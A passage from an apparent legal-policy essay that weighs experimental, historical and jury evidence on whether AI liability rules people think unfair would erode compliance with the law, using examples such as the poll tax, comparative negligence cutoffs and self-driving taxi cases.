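| A long sentence for a new tax crime means it is wrong | 5.25 | 4.63 | 5.16 | 4.34 |
| Would report someone who took an arrowhead from a historic site | 5.93 | 5.14 | 5.65 | 4.95 |
| Would hand in a gun found in an alley | 6.66 | 5.56 | 5.40 | 4.32 |
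| Would report a neighbour with too many dogs | 5.15 | 4.59 | 4.75 | 4.43 |
| Would go back to pay a forgotten gas station bill | 7.05 | 5.69 | 6.63 | 5.63 |
| Would go back to pay a forgotten restaurant bill | 7.15 | 5.71 | 6.47 | 5.84 |

In the first study, the average answer to each of eight questions fell, by nearly one point on average. The researchers also asked four questions on similar topics but mention them only in a footnote, and answers to those did not change. If those four averages stayed exactly the same, the average fall across all 12 questions was about 0.6 points. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected when they saw the same questions again.

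The second study avoids that last problem and is the strongest experimental evidence for the theory. The unjust cases significantly lowered agreement with six of the eight statements. They made no significant difference to reporting the dogs and slightly raised agreement about online comments, contrary to the theory. Across all eight statements, agreement was about 0.7 points lower after the unjust cases. Ratings of how well the imaginary courts gave people what they deserved were 2.8 points lower, a gap four times as large. People who had lost a lot of faith in the courts were therefore only a little less willing to help or obey them.

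Only the two statements about unpaid bills concern obeying the law, and Robinson and colleagues admit that fear could explain the answers to them. Someone whose courts hand out absurd sentences has a good reason not to go back to a gas station and admit to not paying.

The researchers used an imaginary country because they doubted that anyone would change their mind about their own courts in a few minutes. That design is sensible, but it makes injustice much more concentrated than in real life. They reply that people forgive accidental injustice more easily than injustice the law intends, so even one striking case can do damage if it follows from the rules. Liability rules produce their results on purpose, so if a court makes a defendant who was 1% at fault pay $99,000, nobody can excuse the bill as a mistake.

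A third study used data from a national telephone survey in 2000 on 141 people who had recently been jurors or witnesses in a criminal case, or lived with someone who had. Those who thought their local courts handled crime well were more likely to say they would go to court over a similar dispute in future. The correlation was 0.28, so one answer accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. Views on whether court procedures were fair predicted willingness to go to court about equally well. The study can't show that bad results put people off, but the survey question was about a choice that the accounting firm's client would face.

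### The failed repetitions

*Putting Desert in Its Place* (Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein, 2013) is the main challenge to this evidence. It reports seven studies on whether people agree about punishment, whether clashes between law and intuition reduce compliance, and whether people care only about desert.

In one study, 530 people ranked crimes in much the same order as Robinson's participants had. But when the researchers added facts such as an apology, an earlier theft or a course of therapy, most people reversed the order in three of six pairs. They agreed much less about specific sentences. For a baby's death in a car, about 95% of answers fell between two weeks in prison and the death penalty. People who divide fault in AI cases also agree more about who is more at fault than about each party's share.

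To study compliance, the researchers asked the same 530 people what the maximum sentences for 17 crimes were and what they should be. The gap between the two answers measured dissatisfaction with the law. Participants then rated how likely they were to commit Nadler's petty offences. The correlation between dissatisfaction and willingness to offend was 0.1 in one half of the sample, too weak to rule out chance, and 0.22 in the other. Even the higher correlation explains only about 5% of the variation in willingness to offend.

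Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein then ran an experiment with 236 people. Some read about six crimes with sentences that earlier participants had judged roughly right, and others read about the same crimes with sentences that were much too harsh or lenient. The two groups were about equally willing to commit Nadler's offences and gave similar answers to Robinson's eight questions. The researchers tried again with 289 new people and more extreme sentences, including 20 years for stealing a T-shirt, and again found no significant difference. In the group with the strangest sentences, the people whose own choices differed most from the court's were the least willing to offend. The researchers suggest that an irrational court may frighten people.

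Chance alone does not convincingly explain these two failures. With about 80 to 95 people in each group, each experiment would miss an effect the size of Nadler's about one time in four or five, but both would miss it only about one time in 20. The difference in materials may matter more. Robinson's participants imagined living under courts that had freed a serial rapist, whereas the Vanderbilt participants read about sentences the researchers had made up. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein think their milder cases are closer to how most people experience the law. If the materials explain the different results, a clash may have to be extreme to affect obedience, and few AI liability rules are likely to produce anything as shocking as Robinson's cases.

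In their fifth study, Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein tested how long the effect lasts. Law students read Nadler's stories and filled in the questionnaire either straight away or seven to ten days later. Those who answered at once scored 38.8 for willingness to offend after the harsh laws and 37.9 after the story about Cash, compared with 35.2 for students who had read neither. After the delay, the scores were 36.6, 35.2 and 35.5, in the same order, and the differences were no longer significant. They accept that Robinson's theory is about repeated injustice, which a single reading can't test. With only 22 to 35 students in each delayed group, the study could also have missed a small lasting effect. Robinson and Holcomb restated the theory in 2022.

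The Vanderbilt team also found that a practical reason can soften people's views of what offenders deserve. In their sixth study, participants who learned about treatment programmes that reduce reoffending chose sentences 26% to 43% shorter than other participants did for the same offenders. Explaining a liability rule's purpose might therefore make it more acceptable, although the Korean pilot on self-driving cars found no such effect.

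### What carries over to AI

None of these experiments involved AI or an award of damages. Most used prison sentences that were wrong by decades, whereas AI liability disputes are usually over money, often between insured companies. The effects would probably be smaller in AI cases, though they could be larger in the rare case where a court bankrupts an employee over one vague instruction.

The largest gaps between AI liability rules and public judgment mostly arise where the law lets a company off, and the evidence on lenient law is the weakest. The story about Cash had no overall effect on students. It had a strong effect on adults, but that may reflect a comparison between two cases, and its effect on law students disappeared within ten days. Robinson's seven cases mix harsh and lenient outcomes, so nobody can tell how much the lenient ones contributed.

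The evidence that unjust laws reduce cooperation is somewhat better than the evidence that they reduce obedience. Robinson's participants were less willing to hand in a gun or report a theft after reading the unjust cases, and fear of the courts is a less likely explanation for this than for the unpaid bills. An employee who thinks the courts always blame the user might likewise keep quiet about a deleted archive, but fear would be an obvious motive because the employee could be held liable.

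People also became less willing to treat the law as a guide to what is wrong, including for a newly created tax crime they knew nothing about. This supports the claim by Robinson and colleagues that people defer to a law they trust in doubtful cases. A case involving a vague instruction to an AI agent would be doubtful in this way.

The participants were students, online volunteers and other members of the public answering for themselves, whereas a company's managers act for an employer and usually have someone checking their work. Mullen and Nadler suspect that anonymity made their participants more willing to misbehave, and a manager who signs off on a safety policy is not anonymous.

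## Laws that lost or kept compliance outside the laboratory

Robinson and Holcomb tell critics who want evidence of real disobedience that no government would let psychologists make its courts more unjust to see whether crime rose. So they turn to history, and describe about ten episodes, from alcohol prohibition in the United States to Northern Ireland in the 1970s, in which a legal system lost respect and people then broke more laws.

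Unlike most of the laboratory studies, these episodes involve real behaviour. But Robinson and Holcomb chose cases in which respect and obedience fell together, so their list can't show how often people keep obeying laws they dislike. Most of the episodes also had other obvious causes of crime. For example, recorded crime in Northern Ireland rose nearly sixfold during the 1970s, but there was an armed conflict at the time.

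### Prohibition

From 1920 to 1933, the US Constitution banned the manufacture, transport and sale of alcohol. According to Robinson and Holcomb, even officials openly ignored the ban, Americans lost trust in the law and broke it more, and the loss of trust spread to criminal laws unrelated to alcohol.

Economists have to estimate how much people drank during Prohibition from the effects of drinking. Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* uses statistics on deaths, mental health and crime. It estimates that consumption fell at first to about 30% of its level before Prohibition, then rose within several years to between 60% and 70% of that level. Consumption was almost the same just after Prohibition ended as in its last years.

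Drinking may have recovered during Prohibition because people obeyed at first and then lost respect for the law, or because the police gave up. García‐Jimeno (2016), in *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*, modelled American cities' enforcement of the ban as depending on local moral views about alcohol and on beliefs about whether Prohibition caused crime. Those beliefs changed with experience. He attributes a 15% rise in the homicide rate to enforcement, and finds that as cities learned this and adjusted, the alcohol market recovered to 60% of its old size. Public opinion matters a great deal in this account, but it works by changing what the authorities do, so drinkers need not have lost respect for the law.

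Profit and easy evasion probably mattered too. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, suggests that the ban may have reduced drinking so little because drinkers did not care much about price, because the ban made alcohol more attractive, or because smugglers evaded rules and taxes so cheaply that prices hardly rose. He found some support for the last explanation. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, estimate that the ban still reduced cirrhosis, a liver disease often caused by heavy drinking, by about 10% to 20%.

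Robinson and Holcomb's more ambitious claim is that disobedience spread to other laws. Homicide did rise, but that may be because people who sell illegal goods can't take disputes to court, and some settle them with guns. *Blind Tigers and Redtape Cocktails* studied South Carolina in the late nineteenth century, when the state restricted liquor sales to its own shops. It found that homicide rates rose by about 30% to 60% in the counties that enforced the law more vigorously. Black-market violence explains that pattern well, although harsh enforcement may also have bred resentment.

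Two of Robinson and Holcomb's other American examples involve no black market. During the Vietnam War, many young men fled the country or faked injuries to avoid the draft, while trust in government fell sharply and crime rose. But draft dodgers may simply have wanted to stay alive, and crime may have risen partly because the large generation born after the Second World War had just reached the ages at which people commit the most crime.

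The 1918 influenza pandemic is a cleaner case, because nobody profited from refusing to wear a mask. A Denver newspaper reported that people almost completely ignored the city's mask order, and in Tucson many arrests did not bring general compliance. So people can defeat a rule they think excessive even when the authorities enforce it. Robinson and Holcomb add that prostitution, drug use and attacks on immigrants also increased, but so much else was happening in 1918 that the mask orders are an unlikely explanation.

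### Britain's poll tax

The best field evidence comes from a tax, which is closer to civil liability than an alcohol ban is. In 1990 Margaret Thatcher's government replaced the local property tax in England and Wales with a flat charge on each adult, known as the poll tax. With few exceptions, a rich landowner and a cleaner in the same area owed the same amount. Many people thought this unfair and refused to pay, and the government brought back a property-based tax in 1993.

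Besley, Jensen and Persson (2019), in *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion*, used data from 346 local councils for 1980 to 2009 and measured evasion as the share of tax due that a council failed to collect. Evasion averaged just under 3% before the poll tax and between 10% and 15% while the tax was in force. In 1993 and 1994, after a new tax had replaced the poll tax, evasion was still 6.3%.

They then divided the councils into those with high and low evasion during the poll tax years. The two groups had looked alike in the 1980s, but evasion stayed higher in the high-evasion group for about ten years after the poll tax ended. Besley and colleagues estimated the total loss at about £5 billion in 2009 money, half of it from the years after the government dropped the tax.

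They tested several rival explanations. Councils run by the Labour Party, which had organised protests, had about 4 percentage points more evasion, perhaps because they were reluctant to chase people for a Conservative tax. The long-lasting gap remained after allowing for Labour control. Some councils might have been bad at collecting money, but evasion of the local business taxes they also collected did not follow the same pattern. Evasion was higher where bills were larger and incomes lower, so some people probably couldn't afford to pay. They adjusted for this too.

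They had no direct measure of how unfair people thought the tax was, so they treated the evasion left over after these adjustments as a sign of perceived unfairness. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because a tax on people is also harder to collect than a tax on houses, since people move.

The slow recovery is the closest field example of the general loss of respect that Robinson and Darley predicted, because evasion continued under the rule that replaced the unfair one. Besley and colleagues explain it differently. When almost everyone pays, people caught evading lose their neighbours' respect. Once many people evade, getting caught is less shameful, so more people evade the following year. This resembles Robinson's argument about social norms, except that the norm weakens because people see others breaking it, whatever they think of the law's moral judgment.

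An AI liability rule is unlikely to set off this kind of spiral. Every adult got a poll tax bill, and millions could refuse to pay together. Only a few companies build AI agents, and a developer that ignored a court award would be easy to find.

### File-sharing

The music-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999, and millions of people were soon copying songs without paying. Copyright law forbade this, but many users saw nothing wrong with it. When each offence was considered separately, copying software was the only one that Nadler's students were significantly more willing to commit after reading about unjust laws.

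Copying was also free, took a few minutes and almost never led to punishment. In 2003 the American record industry tried to change this by suing individual users, and it sued thousands over the next five years. In 2009 a jury ordered a Minnesota woman, Jammie Thomas-Rasset, to pay $1.92 million for sharing 24 songs. After further court proceedings, she owed $222,000. To most people, that must have looked far out of proportion to the harm, which is what Robinson's theory warns against.

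The music industry gave up its mass lawsuits in 2008. Illegal downloading later declined as people took up cheap or free legal streaming, even though copyright law had not become more lenient. If contempt for the law had been the main cause of illegal downloading, better legal options should not have reduced it so much. Contempt may still have made people more willing to copy music when that was the easiest option.

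An accounting firm whose AI agent deletes a client's archive would find it harder to get away with breaking the rules than a teenager who copied music illegally, because the client will notice the missing archive, while record companies rarely noticed any particular copy. But the client may not know that an AI agent deleted the archive, and the firm could blame a faulty disk.

### Surveys of legitimacy and obedience

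Historical episodes change many things at once, while surveys let researchers compare people who live under the same laws but think differently about them. In the best-known survey, Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984 and 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. He also asked whether they thought each act was wrong, whether they felt obliged to obey the authorities, and how likely they thought they were to get caught.

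Robinson and Holcomb report the relative weights of people's motives for obeying the law as 0.33 for morality, 0.11 for legitimacy and 0.02 for deterrence. They conclude that getting results right matters nearly three times as much as having fair procedures. But Tyler measured morality by whether people thought the acts themselves were wrong. Someone who thinks theft is wrong may never shoplift, whatever they think of the courts. The 0.33 weight is therefore good evidence that people obey rules they agree with, but much weaker evidence that one unjust rule makes them disobey others.

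Walters and Bolger (2018), in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, combined 64 studies with about 112,000 participants in total. They looked at how legitimacy and procedural justice, the researchers' term for fair procedure, relate to compliance and to each other. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, both had only small correlations with compliance but a moderate one with each other:

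| Relationship | All studies | Studies that followed people over time |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy and compliance | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Procedural justice and compliance | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Procedural justice and legitimacy | 0.47 | 0.37 |

A correlation of 0.14 means that legitimacy accounts statistically for about 2% of the variation in compliance. The figure of 0.23 comes from only seven samples. It falls to 0.19, or less than 4% of the variation, after a correction for small studies with weak results that may never have been published. The sample most comparable to a company that owes money is probably the one of 359 Australian tax offenders, in which the correlation was 0.22.

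Critics of Robinson object that his studies measure what people intend to do, not what they do. Walters and Bolger found that the link between legitimacy and compliance did not differ significantly between studies of intentions and studies of actual offending, which offers some reassurance. In the studies that followed people over time, fair treatment had no direct link to compliance once the researchers allowed for legitimacy. If fair treatment helps, it seems to do so by making authorities look more legitimate.

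These studies measure legitimacy, but Robinson's theory is about the law's reputation for blaming the right people. None of the studies can show how much an unpopular liability rule would lower legitimacy or that reputation.

The correlations also don't prove that legitimacy causes compliance. Nagin and Telep argue in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020) that nobody has shown that treating people more fairly changes their view of the law and thereby makes them obey it. People form these views over a lifetime, from their family, community, culture and history, so a few encounters with the police may change little. The same upbringing could also lead someone both to trust the courts and to pay their taxes.

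Tyler disagreed in a 2017 exchange with Nagin and Telep. According to *Recent Publications on Procedural Fairness* (2017), he argued that experiments and other causal studies from different fields were enough to go ahead with police reform. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* agrees with the critics. It accepts that perceived fairness and legitimacy are correlated, but finds little evidence that deliberate efforts to police fairly will greatly improve cooperation, or that fair procedure matters more than fair outcomes.

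Nagin and Telep's argument also applies to Robinson's theory. If a lifetime of experience shapes people's respect for the law, a single rule about AI can't change it much. But they also doubt that fair policing reduces crimes such as robbery and assault, because the bans on those acts have long been seen as legitimate. Rules about AI agents are too new to have that lasting legitimacy, so people's willingness to follow them may depend more on what they think of the rules themselves, or of the government that made them.

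### Rules that make people pay without blaming them

Several long-lived rules make people pay for harm they caused without doing anything wrong. Their survival suggests that a clash with intuitions about blame is not enough to destroy compliance.

Workers' compensation is the oldest large example in the United States. Before the 1910s, a worker who lost a hand in a machine usually had to sue and prove that the employer had been careless. In 1910, New York passed a law that made employers in dangerous trades pay regardless of fault. The state's highest court struck it down the following year because it took money from employers who had done nothing wrong. New York's voters amended the state constitution in 1913 to allow such laws. The US Supreme Court upheld New York's new law in 1917, and by 1920 most states had a workers' compensation law.

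Workers got quick, certain but limited payments and lost the right to sue their employers for negligence. Employers had to pay for accidents they could not have prevented, but they no longer had to fear a ruinous verdict and could insure against the cost. An employer could think it unfair to pay for such accidents and still prefer the arrangement.

Vicarious liability has lasted for centuries without any such bargain. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in the 1890s that making one person pay for another's wrong went against common sense, but courts kept the rule. The employer chooses and directs the employee, profits from the work, and usually has more money. Employers have had little reason to fight the rule, since insurance covers most of the cost and paying does not label them wrongdoers.

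Companies resented strict product liability. In 1963 California's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer could be liable for a defective home power tool without proof of carelessness, and most other states adopted similar rules over the next two decades. The judges reasoned that manufacturers could buy insurance and spread the cost across all their customers. By the 1980s, manufacturers and insurers were complaining about the size of awards, and many state legislatures limited damages or gave companies new defences. Companies mostly fought the rule through lobbying and lawsuits. They had lawyers and political influence, so they could try to change it without openly defying it.

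Congress created a fund for vaccine injuries in 1986, after lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had driven manufacturers out of the market. The fund is paid for by a small tax on each dose. Families can collect for a listed injury without proving that anyone was careless, but they must apply to the fund before suing a manufacturer. The fund has kept manufacturers in business, but some families and critics of vaccines object that it lets companies avoid answering for their products in court, an objection that larger payments would not resolve.

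New Zealand went furthest in separating compensation from blame. Since 1974 a public scheme has paid for treatment and part of lost earnings after almost any accidental injury, whoever caused it. In return, injured people can't sue for compensation. Levies on employers, workers and vehicle owners fund much of the scheme, so the person who causes an accident pays little of its cost. Governments of both main parties have changed the scheme many times but have kept both the no-fault cover and the bar on suing.

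No-fault car insurance fared worse. Massachusetts introduced it in 1971, and more than a dozen American states followed. Each driver's own insurer paid for that driver's injuries, and only people with serious injuries could sue. Supporters had promised lower premiums, but in several states premiums rose, and some, including Georgia, Connecticut and Colorado, went back to fault-based systems. Careful drivers could reasonably resent that reckless ones did not have to pay, and this may have made repeal easier, but price seems to have been the main complaint.

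These examples show that liability without fault can last when the people who pay can insure, pass on the cost or get something in return. They do not prove that the public approves of it, since a rule can survive for decades without most people thinking it fair or even knowing it exists. A developer that had to pay for every archive its agents delete would be in a similar position to a manufacturer in the 1960s. It would probably complain, raise its prices and lobby, but still pay.

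### Paying and being condemned

People seem to judge punishments by stricter standards than payments. Robinson and Holcomb describe an experiment by Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson in which participants read about three previously mild-mannered people who each killed someone. One killed out of jealousy over work, and the other two killed because of brain tumours, only one of which doctors could remove. Participants could choose prison, a mental hospital or release for each killer. For the jealous killer, 86% chose prison, compared with 21% for the killer with the operable tumour and 7% for the killer with the inoperable one.

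Most participants objected to punishing the people with tumours but were still willing to confine them. Confinement in a hospital is a heavier burden than most damages awards, yet participants accepted it without assigning blame because its purpose was to keep others safe. The finding comes from cases of killing, so extending it to damages is an inference, but it fits the history of liability. Robinson and Holcomb list strict liability among the criminal law doctrines that regularly produce punishments the public finds too harsh, but in civil law, strict liability for products has lasted more than sixty years.

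The poll tax shows one limit of the distinction. Owing it carried no condemnation, but millions of people still refused to pay. Rich and poor owed the same amount, got nothing new in return, and could not pass the cost on. A rule that made the accounting firm's employee personally repay $100,000 for a vague instruction would be more like the poll tax than like workers' compensation. People would probably see it as a punishment, regardless of its legal label.

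Victims can also accept who pays and still object that nobody has been condemned. In November 2010 an explosion at the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand killed 29 men. The accident scheme covered the families, as it would after any accident. The mine's former chief executive was charged under safety law, but in 2013 prosecutors dropped the charges under an arrangement that paid the families and two survivors NZ$3.41 million. The widow of one victim and the mother of another challenged the decision. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that the authorities had acted unlawfully by dropping the charges in exchange for money.

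The families had already received the money and were not asking for more. A fund for AI accidents could run into the same trouble after a death if it paid the victim's family promptly but nobody publicly examined what the developer had known.

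## How juries, judges and prosecutors treat rules they find unfair

Judges, juries and prosecutors can weaken a liability rule they think unfair, even if the developer, the firm and the employee are all ready to obey it. If the accounting firm's client sues over the lost archive, a judge decides which claims can go ahead. In the United States, a jury often then decides who was at fault and how much the client lost. If anyone had committed a crime, a prosecutor would decide whether to charge them.

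Jurors can find for a defendant against the evidence. They can also avoid triggering the rule, for example by finding that the employee's instruction wasn't careless, or they can award less money. Prosecutors can decline to charge, and victims' lawyers can turn down a case because they expect a jury to dislike it. Researchers know least about the cases nobody brings, because there is no verdict to study.

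In *Gentle Nudges vs. Hard Shoves* (2000), the legal scholar Dan Kahan explains how a harsher law can be enforced less than a milder one. Officials and jurors feel a duty to apply the law, but they are also reluctant to condemn people more than they think is deserved. They still enforce a law that is only slightly harsher than their own view, and the public may gradually adopt the stricter view. When a law is much harsher, their reluctance outweighs their sense of duty, so police make fewer arrests, prosecutors bring fewer charges, jurors acquit and judges sentence lightly. The public sees this and concludes that the conduct can't be very bad, which strengthens the attitude that lawmakers wanted to change. Kahan's examples include date rape and drunk driving, and he advises lawmakers to start mildly and tighten the law later.

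His argument applies most directly to the senators' proposal to make some users of advanced AI criminally liable. If a statute required prison for a user whose agent broke into a bank after a harmless request, prosecutors would probably use it rarely. Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new law on automated decisions, so that office's reluctance could leave the law's duties unenforced.

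But Kahan writes about laws that condemn too much, and officials can do less about laws that are too lenient. A prosecutor can't charge a developer with a crime that doesn't exist, and a jury never hears a claim that the judge has dismissed. Jurors can make up for a lenient rule only if they still hear some version of the case.

### From open defiance to adjusted facts

Nullification is easiest in a criminal trial. Conrad (2022), in *Jury Nullification as a Defense Strategy*, argues that jurors have a right to acquit when they think a law is unjust. Courts generally accept only that jurors have the power to do so. They have it because a criminal jury can answer "not guilty" without giving reasons, and the state can't retry someone who has been acquitted. Nadler's mock jurors used the same power when they refused to send a man to prison for life over a shopping cart.

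Civil jurors have less freedom, because a judge can overturn a verdict that the evidence can't support, but some have still defied the law openly. The legal historian Nelson describes a case in colonial Massachusetts in which the judges told a jury that an earlier court ruling barred a shipowner's claim. The jury awarded substantial damages anyway, and the judges let the verdict stand. In practice, this stopped Britain from enforcing its trade laws in the colony.

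Nelson's modern example is contributory negligence, the rule that a victim who was even slightly careless gets nothing. Best and Donohue (2012), in *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, quote a New York trial judge who wrote in 1970 that, as every trial lawyer knew, the jury would probably have ignored this rule and reduced the victim's award instead. Judges also softened the rule with exceptions, such as for cases in which the defendant had been reckless. The number of states that reduced awards in proportion to the victim's fault, instead of refusing them, rose from seven in 1969 to more than 25 in 1974 and 46 by the mid-1990s. One argument for the change was that the old rule made jurors lie.

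In 2012, Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia still had the old rule. If the accounting firm's client sued in one of them, a jury that thought the client 5% at fault for not keeping its own copy would have to award it nothing. Many juries would probably decide that the client had not been careless at all. That couldn't be called defiance, because it is the jury's job to decide whether someone was careless.

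### What real juries did near the cutoff

Many of the states that abandoned contributory negligence still bar victims from collecting if their share of the fault is above a cutoff, most often 50%. With that cutoff, the accounting firm's client would collect $50,000 if a jury found it 50% at fault and nothing at 51%. Other states have no cutoff, so a victim who is 80% at fault still collects 20% of the damages.

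Best and Donohue compared 823 jury findings from 2001 and 2005, of which 388 came from states with no cutoff and 435 from states with one. The table shows how often juries put the victim's share of the fault in each range.

| Victim's share of the fault | States with no cutoff | States with a cutoff above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0–39% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| 40–49% | 12.1% | 19.5% |
| Exactly 50% | 16.0% | 20.9% |
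| Above 50% | 21.9% | 7.6% |

The gap in the bottom row grew to about 21 percentage points after they adjusted for case type, the people involved and each state's population. They conclude that jurors who think a victim is slightly more than half to blame often report a lower percentage so that the victim gets some compensation.

Best and Donohue compared states that already had different rules, and could not assign cutoffs to juries at random. A victim who expects to take most of the blame has little reason to sue in a state with a cutoff, and good reason to settle. Best and Donohue accept that this probably explains why so few victims there had very large shares of the blame. But they argue that it can't explain the extra jury findings just below the cutoff, because no lawyer can predict a jury's percentage that precisely.

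The mix of cases that went to trial explains some of those extra findings. If most cases above 50% never reached trial, the share in every other range would rise. From this effect alone, the share between 40% and 50% would go from about 28% to about 33%. The actual share was 40%, so jurors probably did adjust their findings, but by less than the raw gap suggests.

The results from Wisconsin don't fit the theory well. Its courts did not tell jurors about the cutoff, yet only one of 28 Wisconsin juries put the victim's share of the fault above 50%. Best and Donohue suspect that the jurors knew the rule anyway. The figure could also be this low because victims with weak cases stayed out of court.

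Jurors can also change the award. In an earlier experiment by Jordan Leibman, Robert Bennett and Richard Fetter, mock jurors who knew about the cutoff assigned victims somewhat less fault but also awarded them less money, so the victims' total compensation hardly changed. James Hammitt and colleagues studied real awards in one state and found that juries gave partly careless victims less than blameless ones even before the court subtracted the victim's share, so the same mistake may have reduced their compensation twice.

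### Telling mock jurors what their numbers mean

Nguyen and colleagues assigned rules to mock jurors at random, which avoided the problem of who chooses to sue. The 199 participants first divided the fault twice. About two-thirds then learned one of four all-or-nothing rules: contributory negligence, a bar on victims at least 50% at fault, joint and several liability, or joint and several liability only for defendants at least 51% at fault. The rest learned only rules under which payments change gradually. Everyone then divided the fault again, while an on-screen calculator showed how much each party would owe.

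Few jurors moved from one side of a threshold to the other. They did so in 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) under the all-or-nothing rules, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the comparison group. Nine of the ten moves helped the victim. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself. When Nguyen and colleagues combined the rules, learning about a threshold raised the share of answers on the victim's side of it by 3.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 7.6.

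Jurors gave reasons for five of the ten moves, and none of those reasons mentioned the threshold or the victim's payment. One juror had blamed the author of the leaked novel for 20% of the loss. After learning about contributory negligence, this juror decided that the author could not have foreseen what the editor would do, and cut the author's share to zero. Another assumed that the company had led the editor to think the manuscript would be safe, though the story contained no such assurance, and raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, just enough to make it liable for the whole award. A third lowered the victim's share in the lost-data case from 50% to 49%, called this "a small adjustment" and repeated their earlier reasons. The juror who came closest to discussing consequences wanted the company behind the weight-loss plan "fined at a higher rate".

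A judge reading these jurors' reasons could not tell whether they were hiding their motive or had interpreted the facts more sympathetically and believed what they wrote.

Nguyen and colleagues take the result as reassurance that jurors would not invent fault by an innocent AI company just to make it cover a poorer defendant's share. The experiment is a weak test of that because it gave participants no obvious reason to find an innocent company at fault. They weren't told whether anyone could afford to pay, and the calculator showed the same total for the victim whether or not the company shared liability. A real juror who sees a software company and a junior employee as defendants can guess which one has the money.

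The experiment is more useful for rules that leave the victim with nothing. Under those rules, 41 answers started close enough to the threshold for a modest change to preserve the award, and jurors made that change in four of them. That is far below the shortfall of about two-thirds that Best and Donohue saw in real verdicts. Selection may explain much of the difference. But the mock jurors had already written down their percentages twice, while real jurors usually hear the rule before they settle on a number. Real jurors also spend days in court with the victim and argue with each other before deciding.

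Courts can limit this kind of adjustment by not telling jurors what effect their percentages will have, though most states in Best and Donohue's sample that have a cutoff do tell them. Judges can also apply the percentages in ways jurors may not expect. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares together under vicarious liability, and the 64% total passed the state's 60% threshold for making one defendant pay the whole award. A jury that split the blame between the accounting firm and its employee could have its percentages combined in the same way.

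### Judges and a self-driving taxi

Rachlinski and Wistrich found that judges were harsher on self-driving cars than on human drivers. At training conferences, they gave American and Canadian judges a short case in which a taxi hits a pedestrian because glare from a mirrored building has blinded either the human driver or the car's sensors. In the first experiment, the pedestrian was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. Judges put 52% of the fault on the defendant when the taxi drove itself and 43% when a person was driving. The jurisdictions in this experiment barred victims who were more than half at fault from recovering damages, so the pedestrian would have collected some money from 67% of the judges in the self-driving version and 51% in the other.

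This may not be bias, because a judge could reasonably think that engineers should have tested the sensors against glare, while a human driver had only a moment to react. The judges' awards in the second experiment are harder to defend. The taxi company had already accepted full liability, and the judges only had to set an award for pain and suffering. The injuries were identical, yet the average award was $330,000 when the taxi drove itself and $256,000 when a person drove. A few very large awards raised both averages, and the median was $100,000 in each version. But only 6% of judges awarded nothing when the taxi drove itself, compared with 13% when a person drove.

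Damages for pain and suffering are supposed to depend on the injury, but Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that some judges may have let their view of the defendant's conduct affect the sum, as mock jurors have done in other studies. If so, awards may supply some of the condemnation that strict liability leaves out, because a judge who thinks a developer was reckless can choose a larger figure. The judges had only about a page of facts and heard no lawyers argue about the car's safety record. Rachlinski and Wistrich think the bias could fade as self-driving cars become ordinary.

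### Who caused it when one of the actors is a machine?

A victim usually can't collect unless the defendant's conduct was closely enough connected to the harm, a test American lawyers call proximate cause. Some scholars treat this as a question of fact, while others think courts decide who ought to be responsible and then call that person the cause. In experiments, people are more likely to say someone caused a harm if they think that person was morally responsible for it, which gives the second view some support.

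In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery asked people eligible for jury service to assign fault when one of the actors was a machine, which most people don't regard as a moral agent. They judged a crash in a partly self-driving car and a racially biased bail decision made with the help of an algorithm. In both, the machine handed control to a person shortly before the harm. Participants put most of the fault on the person, and less on the machine, its developers or the company responsible for it, even when the person had almost no chance of acting well. When one human handed control to another, participants divided the fault equally.

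The more participants regarded someone as capable of moral choice, the more fault they assigned, and the same held when Avery asked about blame, legal liability or proximate cause. Jurors could therefore shift liability from a developer to a user without disobeying any instruction, by sincerely finding that the user was the cause. California's ban on blaming the AI's autonomy would not prevent this, because defendants can still present evidence about causation.

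Other experiments, such as those by Stojilović and colleagues, found that participants blamed companies heavily. This may be because Avery's human operators had the last chance to prevent the harm, while the occupants of a fully self-driving taxi don't. The accounting firm's employee would be in a worse position if the agent had asked "Delete these files?" and the employee had clicked yes without looking. A confirmation step would make the deletion less likely, but it might also make jurors more willing to let the developer off. Avery found that teaching participants how badly people perform when a machine suddenly hands them control reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

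### Doctors who follow or ignore AI

Medicine has the most evidence on how jurors judge a professional who uses AI. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2021) explains that doctors will rely on AI even when its advice looks odd if following it protects them from liability, but will ignore unusual advice even when it is right if any departure from standard practice exposes them to a lawsuit. Legal scholars had expected the second outcome. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer then tested potential jurors and found that doctors who follow AI may face less liability than scholars thought, according to Medical Xpress' *Potential jurors favor use of artificial intelligence in precision medicine* (2021).

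In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 1,202 American adults. In the story, a doctor consults the hospital's AI system about a cancer patient's chemotherapy. The system recommends the standard dose or an unusual one, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

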